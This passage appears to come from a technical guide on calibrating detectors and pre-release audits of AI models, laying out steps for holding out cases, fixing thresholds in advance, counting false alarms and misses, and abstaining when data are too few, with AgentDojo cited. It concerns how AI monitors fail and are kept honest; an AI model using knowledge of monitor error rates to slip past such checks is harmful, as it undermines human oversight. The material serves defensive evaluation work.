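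2. Hold out negatives. Set aside cases that never train the detector, and keep related cases, such as variants of one task, out of both sets at once. Count only the independent ones. To cap the miss rate instead, hold out positives in the same way.
3. Lock the threshold. Choose the lowest one that the rank calculation allows, or the highest if the cap is on misses. Record it with the version of the model and the detector before looking at any test results.
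4. Test once, on separate data, and report the false alarms and misses as counts for each kind of case. If the FPR is far above the limit, as in AgentDojo, moving the threshold until the test looks right will turn the test data into calibration data. The developer then needs new calibration cases that resemble deployment more closely, and a new test.
5. Recheck after every change to the model, the detector or the typical input, using stored harmless cases and some known positives.
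6. Abstain when there are too few cases to support the limit. An operator who monitors traffic can record scores without acting on them until enough harmless cases have accumulated, which may take only hours.

Abstaining is harder when the decision is whether to release a model, because the developer must either halt or release it while waiting for more data. The audit's score is still evidence, and the developer can act on a best estimate of the audit's error rates, as Vickers and colleagues recommend for medical tests. But with only 20 sound models to calibrate on, the developer can't claim with 95% confidence that the audit halts fewer than 14% of sound models.
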